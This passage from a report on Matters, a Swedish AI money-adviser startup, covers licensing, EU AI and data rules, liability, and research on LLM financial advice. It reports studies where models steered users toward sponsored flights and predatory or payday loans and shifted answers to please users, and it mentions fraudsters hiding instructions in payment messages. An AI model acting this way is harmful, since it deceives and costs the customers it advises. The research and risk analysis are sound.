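**"Move this into that fund"** is investment advice, so Matters would need a licence under the Securities Market Act, or a partner that has one. Finansinspektionen (2025), a form for registering smaller financial businesses, states that advice on financial instruments requires this licence instead of a registration. The firm has to ask about the customer's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses, and explain in writing why the fund suits them. These rules don't cover general information, such as the fact that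 high fees reduce returns.

These rules are unlikely to change soon. In November 2026, the European Parliament rejected an agreed directive on protecting retail investors, which left the matter with the Council, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from the Parliament's research service, EPRS.

**"Take this loan to replace those"** is a recommendation about credit. If Matters arranged the loan with another lender, as Sambla does, it would need a licence as a bank or credit market company unless an exemption applied. It would need the same licence to make the loan itself. The lender would have to check whether the customer could afford the loan. If Matters earned a commission, it would have the same incentive as a loan broker to suggest a bigger loan.

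The most valuable advice for many Swedes, such as "Move SEK 50,000 to a savings account at another bank", doesn't require an investment licence, because an ordinary deposit isn't a financial instrument. Matters could therefore start correcting the costliest mistake described earlier, leaving savings idle, with only light permissions.

Keeping a language model from giving advice that requires a licence is harder than restricting an ordinary budgeting app, which can only display what its developers put there. A customer who is told to save more will naturally ask where, and then which fund the software would choose. Without a licence, Matters has to make sure the software never recommends one, however the customer phrases the question.

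### Rules for AI and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Matters can meet it with a clear label in the chat. It would have to take more care if the adviser phoned customers in a human-sounding voice.

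Credit scoring faces much heavier rules. The Act classes AI systems used to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those used to detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. High-risk systems need risk management, good data and human oversight.

These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The amendment entered into force on 27 July and did not change the general date for the transparency duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into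 force*.

The delay probably won't help Matters much, because the company would need a licence before it could lend. If licensing took as long as it did for Northmill, Matters wouldn't have one until 2029.

An adviser that only helps with budgets and savings isn't a credit scoring system. But if it also estimated how much debt a customer could afford, and Matters used that estimate to approve a loan, the high-risk rules would probably apply to that part of the software.

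Data protection law restricts automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the customer can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

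Refusing someone a loan is clearly serious enough, while moving SEK 500 between a customer's own accounts almost certainly isn't. Freezing an account because a model flags possible money laundering could be serious enough, since the customer may be unable to pay rent.

A firm can't avoid these limits by separating the credit score from the lending decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Having a person at Matters approve whatever the model suggested would be unlikely to satisfy the law.

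The Consumer Credit Directive adds a similar right for borrowers. Someone whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for an explanation and for a human to review the decision. Matters would need staff to handle these requests, which would slightly reduce its savings from automating lending.

### Who is liable when the adviser is wrong?

The company is usually responsible for what its AI system does, because the system itself can't be sued. For investment advice, EU rules explicitly leave the firm responsible for judging what suits the customer, even if a machine does the work. Under Swedish law, a financial adviser may also have to pay for losses caused by negligence.

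Courts are unlikely to accept that a company isn't responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision isn't binding in Sweden, but a Swedish court would probably be no more sympathetic to that argument.

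Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment depends largely on whether the customer approved it. If the adviser sends money without the customer's approval, the payment is unauthorised and the customer's payment provider normally has to refund it. In Sweden, the customer bears at most SEK 400 unless they were grossly careless. If the adviser suggests the wrong recipient and the customer taps "approve", the payment is probably authorised, and the customer has to argue that Matters gave negligent advice. An approval step like Ryt's prevents some mistakes, but it can also shift the cost of the rest to the customer.

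Customers are in the weakest position when they receive ordinary guidance. Someone who follows a bad budget has to show that Matters was negligent, that the advice caused a loss and how large the loss was. They can take the dispute to Sweden's National Board for Consumer Disputes for free, but its decisions are only recommendations.

The language model's supplier is a less likely target. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for money lost through bad advice. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Matters may be able to recover some of its costs from the supplier, depending on their contract.

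Small errors could be expensive for Matters because the same software advises every customer. Suppose it misreads an account's interest rate as 2.5 percent instead of 0.25 percent and tells customers to move SEK 100,000 there. Each would earn SEK 2,250 a year less than at 2.5 percent, too little to be worth a lawsuit. But if 10,000 customers followed the advice, compensating them all for one year would cost Matters SEK 22.5 million, almost half of what it raised.

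## Does an AI adviser change how people spend and save?

Tech.eu says Matters aims to help people manage their spending, save more and improve their financial wellbeing. A bank can measure spending and saving from account data. Financial wellbeing means how well a person can meet current costs and absorb a financial shock, and how secure they feel about their future finances. It is harder to measure because someone has to ask people how secure they feel.

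### Measuring financial wellbeing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that protects customers of banks and lenders, published one widely used scale in 2015. The scale has ten statements. People say how well six of them describe them, such as "I could handle a major unexpected expense", and how often the other four are true, such as having money left at the end of the month. Each answer gives 0 to 4 points, and a table converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, adjusted slightly for age and for whether an interviewer asked the questions. American adults averaged 54 in the agency's 2016 survey.

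A higher bank balance doesn't always mean higher wellbeing. Someone can add SEK 5,000 to their balance by putting off a visit to the dentist or paying for groceries with a credit card. Spending SEK 10,000 of savings to replace a broken washing machine lowers the balance, but that is what the savings were for. It's best to measure both the balance and the wellbeing score, because a cheerful chatbot might raise the score by making people feel more secure without changing their finances.

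Matters' promise combines the claims that its adviser gives good advice, that customers follow it, and that their finances improve as a result. Each claim can fail separately. For example, customers may ignore good advice, or save as advised but offset the savings by borrowing on a credit card.

### How good is AI money advice?

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write to an AI in their own words, describing their finances and asking how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers sent these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from age 22. Each year, a simulated person sent a request written by a participant of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match. A second model turned the advice into amounts, and the simulation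 then drew that year's pay, job losses and investment returns at random.

Much of the advice was sensible. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while over a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less. High-yield savings accounts came up in 59 percent of the answers, but only 3.5 percent of the respondents had mentioned them. This suggests that an AI would bring up better accounts without being asked, which would help the many Swedes with idle savings who need to hear about them.

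The advice was too thrifty, though. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model told them to cut their spending by a similar share even when they had plenty of savings. It also advised retirees to withdraw very little. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's enjoyment compared with this year's, which is normally a little below 1. The advice fitted a factor of 1.034, as if people preferred to enjoy their money later even when they gained nothing by waiting. An adviser like that would raise people's balances but could still make their lives worse. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend too much saving because people tend to save less than they are told to.

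The advice improved when the researchers wrote a more detailed request that listed the person's finances, set out assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. The discount factor fell to 0.99, and spending dropped less after a job loss. Adding the financial details to people's own requests made little difference, so the instructions and assumptions probably accounted for most of the improvement. If so, Matters can't rely on account data alone to make its adviser good.

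The researchers got similar results with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so the thriftiness isn't unique to GPT-5.2, which is no longer a current model.

The choice of model makes more difference on technical questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a personal finance test divided by topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most consistent, with near-perfect scores on topics such as whether to buy or rent a home. On income tax planning, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent among six closed models, which are available only through their owners' services, and from 10 to 30 percent among six open models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models have since replaced the top scorers, but the gap still suggests a risk for a startup that might run an open model to save money or keep customers' data on its own computers.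 The open models were also less reliable on questions that depend on a country's rules, and an adviser in Stockholm has to apply Swedish tax rules correctly.

### One answer, very different advice

Even the latest models can give unstable advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines a question that investment advisers commonly ask customers, how much risk they are willing to take. In an American survey that asked the same people this question in 2007 and 2009, 41 percent changed their answer.

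The researchers gave 800 of these households' profiles to seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They ran each profile once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request changed the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. For a customer with SEK 200,000 in savings, a 30-point change would move SEK 60,000 into or out of stocks.

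Some change is reasonable, since people's attitudes do change. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much by treating an answer as a true attitude plus random noise. The best estimate of the attitude is then

m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here x is the customer's answer and m is the answer predicted from their age, income and other facts. The answer's reliability, ρ, was 0.47, and the facts explained 21% of the variance in answers (R² = 0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so if a customer's answer moves one step on the four-step scale, the adviser should assume that their attitude has moved by about a third of a step. This discount would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

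Asking the customer a clarifying question also works. In a scripted test, one question reduced the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the customer then corrected the answer. Simply warning the models that the answer was unreliable had a side effect. They advised people unwilling to take any risk to put 22 percent in stocks instead of 4 percent.

Matters may not offer investment advice at first, because that requires a separate licence. But it will probably ask customers how much they can save each month, and people may be just as inconsistent about that. The adviser could check their answers against their bank statements.

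### Can customers tell when the advice is bad?

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, answered an AI adviser's questions about their preferences, discussed four companies' shares with it, and ranked the shares. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

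| AI adviser | Match with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 |
| Personalised, all participants | 0.31 |
| Personalised, after it had understood the investor's preferences | 0.48 |
| Personalised, after it had misunderstood them | −0.23 |

Personalisation helped a lot when the adviser had understood the customer and did harm when it hadn't. Yet participants rated the personalised and unpersonalised advisers almost the same, except on how much information they provided. In a second comparison, an outgoing adviser led to worse rankings than a careful one (0.12 against 0.26), but people were more willing to use the outgoing one.

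The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, in late 2024, so its accuracy shows little about what Matters could build now. The finding that people had trouble recognising bad advice is less likely to be out of date, because improving the software doesn't help customers spot it. The participants were a small group playing made-up investors, though, and people may be more critical when their own money is at stake. Still, Matters shouldn't take high customer ratings as proof that its adviser works.

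Customers may also prefer an adviser that agrees with them. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested models on financial tasks after giving them user preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. Most models' answers shifted towards the user's preference, usually without acknowledging it. Open contradiction from the user had less effect. This is a problem for a personal adviser, which will learn a lot about its customers' tastes. If a customer has talked excitedly about a new car for weeks, the adviser should still tell them when they can't afford the loan.

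### Advisers that sell

An AI adviser can also favour products that earn money for its owner. Matters has announced no such plan, but it could earn commissions as loan brokers do.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. When choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent. In another test, where the sponsors sold predatory loans, GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71 percent of the time.

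*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far behind today's models. In one test, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small and very expensive loans, to a user in financial distress. The open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Because the models were following instructions, the result mostly shows that they obey the company that runs them, even when this hurts the user.

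Users could easily guard against the expensive flights by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent. But people have to know to ask, and Maier and colleagues don't think comparing prices solves the problem of harmful loans.

People also act on what such chatbots recommend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five was secretly sponsored. Of those using a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the chatbot lowered its share only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the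 chatbot to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7 percent, but hardly anyone could identify the promoted books.

People probably choose a loan more carefully than a free book. But an adviser that customers trust could still send many of them to the wrong product, and few would notice. Matters could reduce the risk by refusing commissions, or by publishing the adviser's instructions and letting outsiders test it.

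### Do people follow money advice?

Saving more means making the same decision month after month, whereas choosing a book takes a few minutes. In July 2026, Choukhmane and colleagues still left the question of whether AI recommendations change people's actual financial decisions to future work. Older tools, such as budgeting apps and text messages, give the best idea of what to expect.

In *FinTech Adoption Across Generations* (2017), Bruce Carlin, Arna Olafsson and Michaela Pagel used account data to study what happened when Meniga, an Icelandic website that shows a person's accounts from different banks in one place, released a phone app. The app made it easier for users to check their accounts, and they paid less in bank fees and penalties. Millennials and Generation X benefited, but baby boomers did not. So information alone can help people avoid charges, though that is a smaller achievement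 than getting them to save.

People seem to respond much more to short, timely messages about their money than to yearly reports. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in *Message received?* (2015) that yearly summaries of account charges had no effect on customers' behaviour. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a banking app paid 5 to 8 percent less in unarranged overdraft charges, and those who signed up for both paid 24 percent less. These customers had chosen the services themselves, so they may have been more careful to begin with. But in a 2018 follow-up, *Sending out an SMS*, banks enrolled customers in alerts automatically, and charges still fell by 21 to 25 percent.

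Messages about spending and saving have smaller effects. In *Fintech Nudges* (2019), Sung Lee found that users of a Canadian money app cut their daily spending by about 5 percent after a message that they were overspending. For someone who spends SEK 12,000 a month by card, 5 percent is SEK 600, many times the fee assumed for Matters. But the study measured reactions to individual messages, and people may not react as strongly to the fiftieth. In *Getting to the Top of Mind* (2016), Dean Karlan and colleagues found that bank customers in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines who received savings reminders saved 6 percent more at the bank than those who didn't.

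Teaching people about money also helps, but it improves their knowledge more than their behaviour. Tim Kaiser and colleagues combined 76 randomised trials in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (2022). They found that education raised knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and improved behaviour by about 0.1, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile in behaviour.

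An AI adviser could plausibly do better than these tools because it can answer follow-up questions, knows the customer's situation and can raise a problem at the right moment. But customers can ignore its messages as easily as they ignore simpler ones.

### What automatic saving adds in the long run

The most famous successes in getting people to save don't depend on advice. Under automatic enrolment, employers sign new staff up for a workplace pension unless they opt out. Under automatic escalation, their contributions also rise in steps. *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, describes an early test at an American company, where employees who accepted planned increases went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 13.6 percent in 40 months.

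James Choi and colleagues found much smaller long-run effects at nine American pension plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). Employees often change jobs, and many withdraw money from the plan when they leave. Some would have joined later without automatic enrolment. Only 40 percent of those with automatic escalation accepted the first increase, and some of them later dropped out. After accounting for all this, Choi and colleagues found that automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income and automatic escalation by another 0.3 percent.

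For someone who earns SEK 38,000 a month, 0.6 percent of income is about SEK 2,700 a year. Escalation would add nearly SEK 1,400. The extra savings are useful but won't transform anyone's finances, and the person has to spend less to save them.

An app could be less effective than a pension at keeping money saved, since customers can empty a savings account in seconds. But emergency savings are supposed to be easy to withdraw. A customer who saves SEK 10,000 and spends it on a car repair is back to a zero balance, but has avoided borrowing.

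### Why early results look too good

Matters will soon have data on its own customers, but comparing their savings before and after they joined would almost certainly make the adviser look more effective than it is.

People who pay for a money adviser have often just decided to get their finances in order. Suppose customers who each save SEK 1,000 a month decide to buy a flat and join Matters. They would have raised their saving to SEK 2,000 without the adviser, and they save SEK 2,200 with it. A before-and-after comparison would show an increase of SEK 1,200 a month, but the adviser caused only SEK 200 of it. Comparing them with people who didn't join would also overstate the effect, because those people weren't planning to buy a flat.

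People may also save in one account by drawing on another or by borrowing. John Beshears and colleagues studied automatic pension enrolment at small British employers in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024). For each month since enrolment, the average employee's pension savings grew by £32 to £38 and their unsecured debt by £7. Borrowing offset about a fifth of the extra saving. The employees didn't seem to be in financial trouble, as fewer of them defaulted on loans.

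The offset isn't always that large. In *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (2021), Paolina Medina and Michaela Pagel studied an experiment in which a Mexican bank sent savings messages to 3.1 million customers. Among those most likely to respond who were already paying credit card interest, savings rose by 5.7 percent, and any increase in card interest was at most $1.39 for every $100 saved. But most of them would have gained more by paying off the card.

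Finally, a change in behaviour may not improve a customer's finances. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (2023), Benedict Guttman-Kenney and colleagues describe an experiment with about 40,000 British credit card customers. They hid the option to pay only the minimum automatically each month. The share who signed up for automatic minimum payments fell by more than two thirds, but after seven months customers' debts were no lower. Many had chosen a fixed payment barely above the minimum, some had set up no automatic payment, and customers made fewer extra payments by hand. Similarly, if Matters reports how many customers have set a budget or a savings goal, that figure won't show whether their finances improved.

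### Should the adviser talk or move the money?

The evidence favours an adviser that moves money over one that only gives advice. Customers have to act on each reminder, but automatic saving continues without them doing anything. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (2014), Raj Chetty and colleagues found that about 85 percent of people in Denmark were passive savers. These people didn't cut their other saving when their employers paid more into their pensions, so their total saving rose. Tax incentives, which work only if people respond to them, affected about 15 percent, who mostly moved money they would have saved anyway.

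Moving money automatically doesn't require AI. Any Swedish bank lets customers schedule a payday transfer to savings. An AI adviser has to improve on that, for example by persuading people to start saving, finding an account with a higher interest rate or adjusting the transfer when a large bill is coming.

Adjusting the amount requires a forecast, and language models may not be the best tool for it. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 32 tasks that involved predicting the economic behaviour of American households, including their consumption and income. Gradient-boosted trees, a conventional statistical method, came first in most tasks, with the leading commercial models close behind. The tasks used survey data, so they don't show how well a model would predict next week's balance from bank transactions. Still, Matters could reasonably use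 a statistical model to set the amount and the language model to explain it.

A wrong transfer can easily cost more than a good one earns. Suppose the adviser moves SEK 3,000 to savings just before an invoice is due, the payment fails, and the company charges a SEK 60 reminder fee. At 2 percent interest, the SEK 3,000 would take a year to earn that back.

Automatic transfers bring other risks. The adviser could move money into savings when the customer ought to use it to repay a credit card. A fraudster could write instructions for the AI in the message field of a small payment, hoping it would treat them as a request from the customer. Customers who trust the adviser will also check their accounts less often, so they may not notice if their savings end up somewhere that benefits Matters more than it benefits them.

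Matters can limit the damage if the adviser is allowed to move money only between a customer's own accounts, always leaves an agreed minimum for bills, and lets the customer reverse a transfer immediately. Sending savings to another bank is riskier but may be worth far more, because other banks often pay better interest. It makes sense to have the customer approve the new account once and to make later transfers there automatic.

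### A trial Matters could run

Matters could test whether its adviser works by randomly assigning new customers to three groups. Random assignment would spread motivated customers evenly, so a difference between the groups would show the adviser's effect.

| Group | What customers get |
|---|---|
| Control | The account and card, with the adviser after two years |
| Talk | The same account, plus an adviser that gives suggestions |
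| Transfers | The same account, plus an adviser that can also move money to savings automatically |

Everyone should get the account free during the trial, because otherwise the control group would pay for an adviser it didn't have. Some people in the control group will use ChatGPT or another assistant for advice, and Matters should let them, since its customers have that alternative outside the trial.

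The main outcome should be a customer's net savings across all their banks, meaning money in accounts and funds minus credit card debt and other unsecured loans. Someone who adds SEK 10,000 to savings but SEK 6,000 to card debt has gained SEK 4,000. Payment account data won't cover all of this, so Matters would also need to check credit records, with customers' permission, and ask customers each year about savings held elsewhere. The second outcome should be the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's financial wellbeing score, translated into Swedish and tested before use, to check whether customers' wellbeing fell even as they saved more.

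The trial should last two years, with results after six, twelve and twenty-four months. The six-month results would show whether customers changed how they spend or save, and the later ones would show whether the change lasted. Matters has to include everyone it assigned to a group in the analysis, even those who closed their account or never opened the chat. Counting only active users would again select the motivated customers.

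The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. Suppose changes in net savings have a standard deviation of SEK 40,000, which is a guess, and Matters wants to detect a difference of SEK 3,000, about what automatic enrolment adds in a year. It then needs roughly 2,800 people per group. If a quarter drop out, it has to recruit about 11,200 in total.

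Two years would cost up to SEK 9.7 million, about a fifth of what Matters raised, assuming the earlier figure of SEK 36 per customer per month for card processing, AI and support. That's a lot for a company that also needs capital for a licence.

A smaller trial could compare only the control and transfer groups and use the wellbeing score as its main outcome. Scores in the United States have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 770 people per group. Allowing for dropouts, the trial would need to recruit 2,050 people in total. It would cost less than SEK 1.8 million. It would probably miss a SEK 3,000 difference in savings, and could reliably detect only differences of about SEK 5,700 or more.

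Whichever version it chose, Matters should publish the plan before the first customer joins and let independent researchers analyse the data. It should also start early, because once every customer has the adviser, there is no control group left, and taking the adviser away from paying customers would be much harder than making new ones wait.
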